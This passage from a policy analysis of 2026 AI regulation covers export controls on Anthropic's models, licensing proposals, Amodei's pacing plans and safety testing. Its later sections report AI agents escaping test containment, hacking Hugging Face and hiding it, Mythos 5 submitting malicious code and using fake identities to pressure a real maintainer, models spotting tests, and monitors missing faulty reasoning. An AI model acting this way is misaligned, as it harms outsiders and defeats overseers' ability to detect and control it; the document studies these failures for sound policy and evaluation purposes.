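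The clearest harm was to people who defend computer systems. Axios reports that the shutdown set back the cyber defences of American allies. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* quotes a security researcher who had reviewed the Amazon findings and called the order an own goal for national defence. Cody adds that Project Glasswing had already found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in important software. He credits them to the same model, but Mythos 5 had been out for three days, so most must have come from the earlier version. No one has counted the flaws that went unfixed because of the order, and defenders could still use older models. The harm was probably real but modest for a shutdown this short.

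Including Mythos 5 was the weakest part of the order. The reported problem was a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards by design, and Anthropic instead relied on choosing its users carefully, so the bypass gave those users little they didn't already have. Cutting off vetted defenders therefore did almost nothing to reduce the stated danger. Commerce restored Mythos 5 first, which supports this assessment.

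The order also gave foreign customers a reason to look elsewhere. Lawfare reports that the Japanese laboratory Sakana advertised a model offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", and that the American defence contractor Palantir urged customers to use open-weight models so that they could control their own fate. These sales pitches do not show how many customers switched, but they suggest how a control on hosted models could become a liability by moving work to systems that no American official or company can monitor.

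### The case for a fast emergency measure

On a Friday afternoon in June, officials had a report that someone had defeated the safeguards on a model that millions of people could use. They could not know how much further the technique would go. They had asked the company to act and believed it had refused. Their formal programme for reviewing models was voluntary, and a new rule would have taken months to write, but an "is informed" letter could take effect the same day.

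The order was also easy to undo, at least technically. If the danger had been real, a few weeks without the model would have done far less harm than a wave of attacks. Since the danger turned out to be small, Anthropic could switch the model back on. Nobody can reverse the release of a dangerous model's weights. The pressure also led to a better classifier and to promises about testing that Anthropic had not made in that form before. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, accepts that the order may have reflected a legitimate security concern and rejects the idea that Washington was aiming a "kill switch" at Europe. CEPA, a think tank, condemns the use of this coercive tool but concedes that voluntary arrangements may need such tools behind them.

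This is a good argument for having an emergency power, but a much less persuasive defence of the order that Lutnick wrote. British and American officials had both reviewed Fable 5 before its release, so they had a basis for judging the new report quickly. Lutnick could have restricted Fable 5 alone, let Anthropic's own staff keep working on the repair, set a date for the order to lapse, and told the company what it had to fix. These changes would have delayed the letter by a few hours at most. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* calls export authority the "fastest and least answerable instrument" available, but a fast order can also be answerable.

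### Models that anyone can download

Commerce could switch off Fable 5 because Anthropic ran it. If the company had instead published the weights, the exclusion for published material would probably have taken the model outside the regulations, and copies would have remained on computers around the world regardless of the law. Export law is therefore strictest on hosted models, which are the easiest to control. Anthropic could block accounts, keep records of use and add a new classifier for all customers at once. The developer of an open-weight model can do none of this after publishing the weights.

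Customers who have a choice of supplier are more likely to switch to downloadable models than Anthropic is to publish its weights to escape regulators, since Anthropic's business depends on keeping them private. Whether customers switch depends on how good the downloadable models are.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap between open-weight and closed models with the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which scores models from different years on a common scale. For each open-weight model, he counted the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with a score of 368.

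| Open-weight model | Score | First closed model at that level | Lag when the weights came out | Lag on 3 December |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot, China) | 337 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 64 days | 93 days |
| Ergo (Amazon, United States) | 323 | Claude Fable 5 | 175 days | 177 days |

Open models' lag behind closed ones grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so any single figure depends on when it is measured. Raschka compares only release dates and finds that several flagship open models since 2024 arrived roughly two to six months behind. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind in 2024 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026, which doesn't suggest a steadily closing gap. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware) reports a similar estimate from Mozilla. On a different index, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55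 when Moonshot announced it in October, and Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) noted that only one closed model scored higher, at 58.

These measures have two weaknesses for judging a security rule. Developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, as Raschka says, so open models are probably further behind the leading companies than the measures suggest. A general index also doesn't measure hacking or biology, so an open model can be close overall but far behind in the areas officials care about.

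Even so, the table gives a rough limit on what the June order could have achieved. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 145 days after Lutnick's letter, and the model scores higher than Fable 5 on Raschka's index. If Commerce had kept the order in place indefinitely, it would have withheld that general level of ability from foreigners for less than five months. A control on a hosted model delays access for about as long as open-weight models lag behind, and for less time if the model is already on sale when the control begins. The delay might be a little longer if the control also made distillation harder, but the developer would then need to know who its users are.

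Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce these risks if officials apply them at the right chokepoints. The most promising is the moment before publication. Until then the weights are private, so the exclusion for published material does not apply. A letter to an American developer at that stage would have a stronger legal basis than the June order did, because the technology itself would be about to leave the company. Such a letter would not affect Moonshot, which is based in Beijing.

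Once a model's weights are published, the remaining chokepoints are physical. Running a large model for many users takes a lot of chips, so the chip and remote access rules still matter for open-weight models. The machines that make the chips are even harder to replace. According to Just Security, controls on these machines still impose real costs and delays, even though controls can no longer decide who leads in AI.

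These physical controls limit how much AI a government or a large company can run. They do little to stop a small group from breaking into one bank, because the group needs only one copy of the model and a few rented machines. Against such attackers, the months before an open model catches up mainly give defenders time to find and fix vulnerable software. A control that also takes away defenders' best tools wastes part of that time.

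## Licensing and approval before release

No American statute required the approval that Lutnick announced for Fable 5. Under a licensing law, developers would routinely apply for approval before releasing a model. An agency would examine the model, and the public would get it only if the agency agreed.

Governments already license drugs and aircraft before release. An airliner suits this method because its maker is a large company that authorities can find, and its design is finished when inspectors see it. It can't carry paying passengers until the agency approves it, so the agency controls when most of the danger to the public begins. Licensing AI models in the same way assumes that each model has an identifiable developer, is finished when it is reviewed, and has a definite moment of release when most of the danger begins.

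### From a Senate hearing to Anthropic's framework

In May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI systems above a certain capability and revoke the licences of companies that broke safety standards. Two months later, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) developed the idea, proposing safety standards, a register of leading models, and enforcement powers that might include licences for wide deployment and possibly for development. It also warned that any check at release faces problems because a model can have dangerous abilities that its developer failed to find, and those abilities can spread to people whom no agency supervises.

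Congress did not act on these proposals, and Anthropic did not press for licensing. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains that in 2023 and 2024 he thought a law written ahead of the risks would probably miss the important ones and create pointless paperwork. Anthropic instead supported laws in California, New York and Illinois that made developers disclose their safety procedures and tests. Amodei changed his position in 2026, after Claude Mythos Preview showed how well a model could find security flaws. He now wanted a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with mandatory tests and the power to block or reverse a release. He called the Trump administration's June 2026 executive order on AI only an incremental step in that direction.

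Anthropic published its detailed proposal, the *Advanced AI Framework*, in the same month. Under the rules that Anthropic (2026) proposes, a developer has duties if it meets both of these conditions:

- It develops models that take more than 10^25 FLOP to train.
- It earns more than $500 million a year from AI, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

A company that trained a model with 10^26 FLOP while earning $300 million and spending $600 million on research would therefore be exempt. The framework covers four risks: biological weapons, offensive hacking, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Anthropic expects that dangerous models may become cheaper to train, in which case adding a capability threshold might make sense. An agency would review the criteria at least once a year.

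A covered developer would test its models for these risks and publish the results, and an independent evaluator would publish a review. The agency could step in if the developer skipped any of these steps, or if the evaluator was unqualified, had a stake in the company, or got too little time or access. It could also step in if either assessment found that the models, as deployed, posed a significant risk of catastrophe despite their safeguards. It could fine the company, bar it from deploying further covered models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use.

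This is weaker than a licence because a developer does not have to wait for the agency's consent. The framework suggests licences for evaluators but not for models. One of its optional safeguards would stop the agency from acting on its own view of the risk. That would prevent a repeat of the June order, but it would also leave officials unable to act under this law on a risk they had spotted and the evaluators had missed.

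### Danger inside the company

Between August and October 2026, METR examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing staff surveys, computing and staffing records, and performance data for released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

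The estimate is quite uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 if METR includes models from other companies. Outsiders can't check most of it because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's team found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors.

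Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, tried to work out how much AI must be helping individual researchers. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. AI progress comes partly from more computing power and partly from better software. If compute supplied a share *c* of earlier progress and has not sped up, then for total progress to run *k* times as fast, software must improve at

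$$m = \frac{k - c}{1 - c}$$

times its old rate. With *k* = 2 and *c* between a third and a half, *m* is 2.5 to 3, which matches her figure. Cotra then assumes that researchers' labour and the computing power for their experiments matter about equally, so labour has to rise by roughly the square of *m*. Allowing for uncertainty, she takes *m* as 2 to 3, which gives a four- to ninefold increase. She raises this to about tenfold because new ideas get harder to find. Anthropic staff informally put the help they get from internal models at about twelvefold. METR's lower figure of 1.4 gives only about 2.6 to 3.2 by the same steps, before the last adjustment.

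On all but the lowest of these figures, a model can affect the world well before its developer applies to release it, because it may already have spent weeks or months helping to build its successor. That doesn't mean the model is dangerous. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. That threshold requires progress to reach twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, citing what it expected from future models.

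Faster progress also makes periodic checks less useful. Under Anthropic's framework, a risk report is due every six months and would include any internal model substantially riskier than the public ones. If progress doubled in speed, each report would cover what used to be a year of progress. Anthropic anticipated this and wrote that reports might have to become more frequent.

Models can also do direct harm before release. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise. They hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find answers to their assignment, and tried to hide what they were doing. Requiring a licence for release would not have prevented this, because the harm happened during testing. A licensing law that required more tests of dangerous abilities would also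 need rules for containing those tests.

### Products that keep changing

An approval is out of date once the product changes. Anthropic's framework requires a new system card, a public report on a model's abilities and risks, when a model on general release is "materially more capable" than any covered model the company has deployed before. Suppose a company updates its model every month and each version is 6% better on some measure. No update is materially better than the last, but after a year the model is twice as good. An agency could catch this gradual improvement by comparing each update with the last version that evaluators examined, instead of the last one deployed. But if a review takes longer than a month, the company would have to hold back updates or run versions nobody had checked.

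Aviation has the same problem, though its products change much more slowly. The FAA approved Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017 as an amendment to a certificate from the 1960s, and Boeing's own employees did much of the certification work on the agency's behalf. A new flight-control feature received too little scrutiny and contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. The FAA misjudged this modification even though it had a fixed design to review, decades of experience and a strong safety record, all of which AI evaluators lack.

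Agents are even harder to license before release, because people other than the developer add many of their abilities. The framework would probably cover a coding tool that the developer builds around its own model, since a major new capability also calls for a system card. It would not cover a customer who gives the model a payment account and lets it run overnight. Aviation authorities deal with a similar problem by licensing the pilot and the airline as well as the aircraft. An AI equivalent would put separate duties on companies that use agents in dangerous settings, such as power grids, and would require the developer to monitor use as a condition of its licence. Developers can monitor the use of hosted models, but not of models that users have downloaded.

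### Models with no applicant

Moonshot did not need American permission to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and no American agency could have required it to ask. A US licensing requirement might mean that such models come out before comparable American ones. By Raschka's figures, Kimi's weights came out 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1, the first closed model with the same score. If a review had delayed Fable 5.1 by 90 days, Kimi would have come out 26 days before it, unless Moonshot's progress depended on access to Fable 5.1.

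Part of Anthropic's framework addresses this gap without licensing. It recommends that governments invest in defences against biological and cyber attacks, "wherever the capability originates". These defences would work equally well whether an attacker used a foreign open-weight model or an American one, but they take years to build.

### Moving the checkpoint earlier

On 30 November 2026 Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined legislation that drops the assumption that danger starts at release. He still opposes a pause, which he calls infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes the main provisions, which differ from the June framework in these ways:

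| | June framework | November plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When the company assesses risk | Every six months, and at major releases | Each time it starts training a new frontier model or using one internally |
| Outside scrutiny | An independent evaluator reviews the company's reports | Government or licensed testers examine models, and evaluators with roughly employee-like access work inside the company |
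| What the government can block | Deployment | Commercial release, internal deployment and training |
| New models in AI research | One of four risks to test for | A waiting period before a much stronger model can help build the next |

Amodei also wants an industry-wide limit on how fast capabilities advance. Parekh (2026) explains in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that the limit would block the training or deployment of models that crossed a capability threshold without matching gains in safety and security.

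At the start of training there is no model to examine, so officials would have to judge the company by its forecasts, its security, its record with earlier models and its plans for stopping the run. This is closer to supervising a bank than to licensing a product such as an aircraft. Bank-style supervision suits AI better in some ways, since examiners based at the company can watch a product that keeps changing. But it relies on examiners who understand the work and don't gradually adopt the company's point of view.

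The waiting period is the newest part of the plan. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version, which The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) contrasts with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends. If a company finished a new frontier model every 120 days, a 14-day wait would cover about 12% of the cycle and a 75-day wait about 63%. The older model could keep doing research in the meantime, so the wait delays only the new model's extra help. Parekh notes that Anthropic will still use new models for safety and security work during the wait. That exemption is sensible, but an inspector would find it hard to police, because making a model more reliable often makes it more capable too.

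Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model from November to January at the earliest. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). This suggests the company treats the start of training as a decision point, which is some evidence that a regulator could too.

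### The charge of regulatory capture

Critics suspect that leading companies want rules to protect their lead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to an earlier essay by Amodei, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. He asks whether the industry should police itself at all. David Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), acknowledged that Anthropic's support for regulation had drawn this accusation before.

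The details of the plan support the charge less than Anthropic's market position does. Amodei writes that no one should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that states should stay free to pass stricter laws in most areas and that compliance should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company that wanted the rules to protect it would ask for the opposite on both points. Mowshowitz agrees with those provisions but thinks that Anthropic's strategy of leading the field to set an example also pushes its competitors to go faster.

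A review with a fixed cost burdens smaller competitors most. A $20 million review would cost 4% of revenue for a company that earned $500 million and 0.04% for one that earned $50 billion. By contrast, a wait that applies only to models well beyond the current frontier would affect the leader first. So the approval rules deserve more suspicion than the speed limits, although a leader might still welcome a slowdown that gave it time to sell what it already had. In the longer run, regulatory capture is more likely to happen in the agency's yearly review of who is covered, where the regulated companies will have the best technical arguments and the most staff.

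### A ban that depends on a definition

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a more drastic bill in September 2026. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that it would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. After that, developers of advanced systems would need federal approval to deploy them. Some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison. Several employees of leading AI companies supported the bill, though it had little chance of passing the Republican-controlled Congress.

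*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's early summary of the bill, defines superintelligence partly as matching or exceeding human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". The bill itself also bans systems with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six such traits, including the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research.

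Del Schlangen, writing in Reason, argues that systems now in use already meet this test. The sponsors said in their press release that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI and can get around restrictions to hack into computers, another listed trait. He concedes it is debatable whether the doubling METR found counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but notes that "automate" has no such qualifier. He adds that the penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones, and that nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a banned system, even internally.

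This criticism is right about the text. Read literally, the ban on possession could apply to someone who had downloaded an open-weight model good at hacking. The word "automate" could even cover ordinary software for choosing training settings, which researchers used long before chatbots.

Sanders worries that a system smarter than people could act independently of human control. If so, a ban that applied only to superintelligence might come too late to enforce. Targeting precursors moves the chokepoint earlier, for the same reason that Amodei moves his. The sponsors also cited the abilities of current models as a reason to act, so they may not regard covering those models as a mistake. Under their early summary, the new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that they expected developers to modify some existing systems.

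If the aim is to stop current frontier models, the bill could state that aim and set a compute or spending limit. If the aim is to stop only what comes next, the bill needs a measure of how much faster research has become, and METR's figures range from 1.1 to 2.9 for one company that had given it extensive access. Casar told a podcast in November that he wants a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. That bill would face the same problem, since the current one uses the term only once and does not define it.

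### When a licence does harm

A licence most easily becomes harmful when people take it as a judgement on something the agency never examined. For example, the evaluators may have checked only whether a model could help design a pathogen, and never tested the agent that someone later built on it. The harm is greater if courts or other regulators also accept the approval as proof of care. Anthropic's framework avoids part of this problem by providing that compliance would give no immunity under state law.

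Delay is the other main way approval rules can outlive the risk they were written for. This happens when a review takes longer than open-weight developers need to catch up. Short reviews, with early access for people who maintain important software, would reduce this problem but not remove it.

Licensing fits one case better than its critics usually allow, that of an American company about to publish the weights of a very capable model. Regulators can identify the company, and the weights will not change after publication. The release happens at a clear moment and nobody can reverse it, so a delay of a few weeks does little harm compared with a mistake. Evaluators would have to test what the model can do after others have retrained it and removed its safeguards, and compare it with the foreign models that people can already download. If it was no more dangerous, refusing a licence would protect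 nobody and would leave users with the foreign models.

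## Mandatory and expected safety evaluations

A licensing agency would depend on test results, and governments have begun asking developers for them without creating such an agency. A testing requirement specifies a list of hazards, a test for each one, a pass mark and a date. For hacking, evaluators might have a model attack a simulated company network a month before its release, and accept the model if it breaks in no more than once in ten attempts. This design assumes that a person will ask for the attack, that the model behaves in the simulation as it would elsewhere, and that people will keep using the version that was tested.

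### Lists of hazards

The European Union's July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but it gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Its safety chapter lists four hazards for the largest models: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, loss of human control over the model, and harmful manipulation of people. Developers who follow it must also look for other serious risks their own model might pose. They set their own thresholds, defined as tiers of capability, and must justify them to the European Commission.

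The US government's current list has one entry, "advanced cyber capabilities". *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave agencies 60 days to build a classified benchmark of these capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models score high enough to be a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and help choose those partners. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) describes the threat as models that find unknown vulnerabilities and write working exploits with little human input.

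A model cannot fail this test, because crossing the threshold only brings it into a voluntary programme. The order also bars any interpretation that would create a licensing requirement, and WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* notes that developers still decide when to release their models. According to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), an earlier draft reportedly asked for up to 90 days of access, but the White House pulled it on 21 May after the president reportedly worried about competition with China.

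President Biden's 2023 order defined dangerous models by three abilities: helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. It required companies training the largest models to send the government the results of their safety tests.

| | US order, 2023 | EU Code, 2025 | US order, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hazards | Weapons of mass destruction, hacking, evading human control | The same three, plus manipulation and any others the developer finds | Hacking |
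| Which models | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above a classified score |
| Who sets the pass mark | Nobody; companies report results | The developer, subject to official review | The NSA, which decides coverage only |
| Date | During development | Before release, with later updates | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get access |
| Force | Mandatory reporting | Voluntary route to meeting a binding law | Voluntary |

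In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues see some continuity with the Biden White House, which secured voluntary promises from leading companies in 2023 to test models before release. The method is similar, but the new order covers a narrower range of dangers. A model that was excellent at biology and mediocre at hacking would not be a covered frontier model. Officials may still examine it, since the Commerce Department has separate voluntary testing arrangements with several developers.

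Because the trigger is a capability benchmark, it should hold up better than a compute threshold when training gets cheaper. Keeping the benchmark secret also makes it harder for developers to train a model to the test, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether the threshold is out of date. The EU's criteria, by contrast, are public, as Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) also notes.

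Keeping the threshold up to date will be hard. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, reports that the length of hacking tasks these models can complete alone has been doubling every few months. If it doubles every four months, leading models will handle tasks eight times as long after a year. The NSA would then have to choose between covering ordinary models and exempting dangerous ones, as those who set compute thresholds do. Because the benchmark is classified, the public may never learn which the agency chose or why.

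### What the score depends on

Extra inference compute weakens compute thresholds, and it also complicates safety evaluations. AISI found that raising the usual limits on inference compute changed agents' measured ability, the difficulty of the tasks they could solve and how fast frontier models seemed to be improving. A pass therefore applies only to the compute budget used in the test.

If a test is too easy to find the upper limit of a model's abilities, evaluators can't use it to show that the model is below a set threshold. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release in June. The model solved some that no public model METR had tried could solve, and METR could not put an upper limit on its abilities. METR concluded that Mythos 5 was roughly in line with earlier progress, based partly on trends and a small amount of information from Anthropic.

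The danger from an agent depends on its abilities and also on whether it will choose a harmful route that nobody asked for. AISI calls testing for this "a significantly harder scientific problem", because evaluators have to find out whether a model will misbehave when it has the chance. In July 2026 the institute got evidence on that question while trying to measure something else.

### The July 2026 test

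To compare two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks, AISI ran seven models on them 122 times. The agents had to retrieve a protected piece of data, and AISI gave them internet access so that they could download tools. It also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, to see what the models could do at their best. Both choices were common practice.

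According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. Another agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the material it had left.

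The behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and later found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI nevertheless judged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on human vigilance because no technical barrier would reliably stop a more capable agent.

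Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone. AISI gives several reasons for their behavior. The task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not succeed within the rules. But agents also misbehaved in runs where the prompt was correct. They had no instruction to leave outsiders alone, because it hadn't been clear that models with alignment training (training meant to make them act as their developers intend) needed one.

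AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models, and admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". It therefore ran its tests on an outdated threat model, even though it had the expertise to update it and did not need to amend a statute first. It had treated the agent as something to measure and had not prepared for the possibility that it would act on outsiders.

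The institute has since tightened its network controls, begun to introduce live monitoring and added checks that each task has a legitimate solution. These changes matter for any law that would require more tests, because testers would run very capable models with their safeguards off more often, and many of them would have less experience than AISI. On 30 July, Anthropic had reported three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cyber tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traces the models' internet access to a misconfiguration in a third party's test environment. These cases, like the Hugging Face break-in, add to the need for rules on containing tests.

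### Replaying the attack

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in a simulation without internet access to find out why Mythos 5 had attacked a real person. An agent on a long task periodically condenses its history into a summary and continues from that. The AISI team took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Then they either let the model continue or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

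After about four such additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When the team let it continue the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When they also added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

This is direct evidence on whether a model's answers predict its conduct as an agent, an inference that *Questionnaire Responses* had called unsubstantiated. Six of the seven models in this part of the study, all but Claude Opus 5.5, often attacked in circumstances where, if asked, they answered that doing so would cause harm. The size of this gap between answers and conduct depends on the question. When the team asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, all Anthropic's. Even so, an evaluator who had relied on questions would have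 given Mythos 5 a good mark on the point where it failed.

Mythos 5's explanations were often poor. It tended to argue that the maintainer was simulated, for instance because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, though many human programmers keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and every one they observed favoured the conclusion that let the model continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training too strongly rewarded finishing tasks, but they had no access to the training data that could confirm this.

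Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs. Anthropic called the behaviour severe, according to Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026). The company's first response, in August, was milder and called for "a broader conversation" about testing agents safely, as quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Anthropic and AISI then shared their findings with each other and published separate analyses on the same day in October. AISI also gave METR access to the transcripts for an independent review.

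### Eight models and a misleading zero

Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated hacking challenges to measure how common the behaviour was. Each had a target the agent was allowed to attack and outsiders it was not allowed to attack. The table gives the share of runs in which a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. When a model stopped short, the table gives the main reason found in its written reasoning. Mythos and Opus are Anthropic's models, and the GPT models are OpenAI's.

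| Model | Tried to attack an outsider | Main reason for stopping |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

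A rule with a pass mark of 1%, for example, would treat the two models at the bottom of the table the same. But GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it met or expected obstacles, so a more skilful model with the same inclinations might have gone ahead. OpenAI's next two models in the table had attack rates of 7% and 32%. They differ from GPT-5.5 in more than skill, and their stated reasons for stopping were better, so their higher rates don't prove this, but they are a good reason to distrust a clean score from an agent that couldn't have done much harm anyway.

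### When a model recognises the test

Models often consider whether their surroundings are real, which can distort evaluation results in either direction. A model that believes the internet it is using is fake may attack more freely than it would in real use, and so look worse than it is. One that believes evaluators are testing its conduct may behave better than usual.

The AISI study has both problems. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% rate may be higher than it would be in real use. The newer Claude models, which rarely or never attacked, were much more likely to note in their reasoning that this might be an alignment test than Mythos 5, which did so in 2% of runs. The fall from 60% to almost nothing could therefore reflect better training or better detection of tests, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't separate the two.

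More realistic tests would help, but they are hard to build. In April 2026 AISI reported that an agent in one of its isolated test environments had identified the institute by name despite countermeasures. The real internet is the most realistic setting, but the July test went wrong there. Evaluators of agents therefore have to trade accuracy against safety, which they rarely have to do when they ask a chatbot about pathogens.

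### One test and months of use

Even a perfectly realistic test covers only a sample of what an agent will do. If a model behaves badly in a fraction *p* of tasks, the chance that evaluators see no bad behaviour in *n* independent runs is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

If an agent fails 1% of the time, it has about a 5% chance of passing 300 independent tests in a row. So 300 clean runs rule out a failure rate much above 1%, with the usual 95% confidence. A company that gives the agent 10,000 tasks a day could still see about 100 failures a day. The calculation also assumes that the daily tasks resemble the tests, but customers will add tools and permissions the evaluators never tried.

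The EU Code partly addresses this by requiring developers to keep monitoring their models after release and to update their risk reports. This works for hosted models but not for open-weight ones. In October AISI reported on open-weight biological models whose developers had filtered dangerous material out of the training data. The filtering worked, but it might not survive fine-tuning, the further training that any user can do.

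Hacking ability also reaches open models quickly. AISI found in July 2026 that two recent Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on its cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The 30 days of early access under the American order are therefore a fairly large part of the time defenders have, which is a reason to use them to repair software as well as to measure models. The order provides for this with a clearinghouse to coordinate finding and patching vulnerabilities.

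### Safe because it is not yet able

Developers also assess their own models, and outsiders then review the assessments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, that is, by pursuing aims their developer did not intend. It first argues that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities, the skills they would need to do serious harm unnoticed. It then argues that known misbehaviour would do little harm, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the damage.

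METR published its review in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk had been low in July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

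It makes sense that METR relied on ability, because when a model keeps failing at a task it is trying to do, that is fairly solid evidence that it can't do it. Evidence of good character is weaker because it comes from tests the model may have recognised, and the *Risk Report* lists undetected test recognition among its limitations. Monitoring has a related weakness. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour in the company's own incident, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified.

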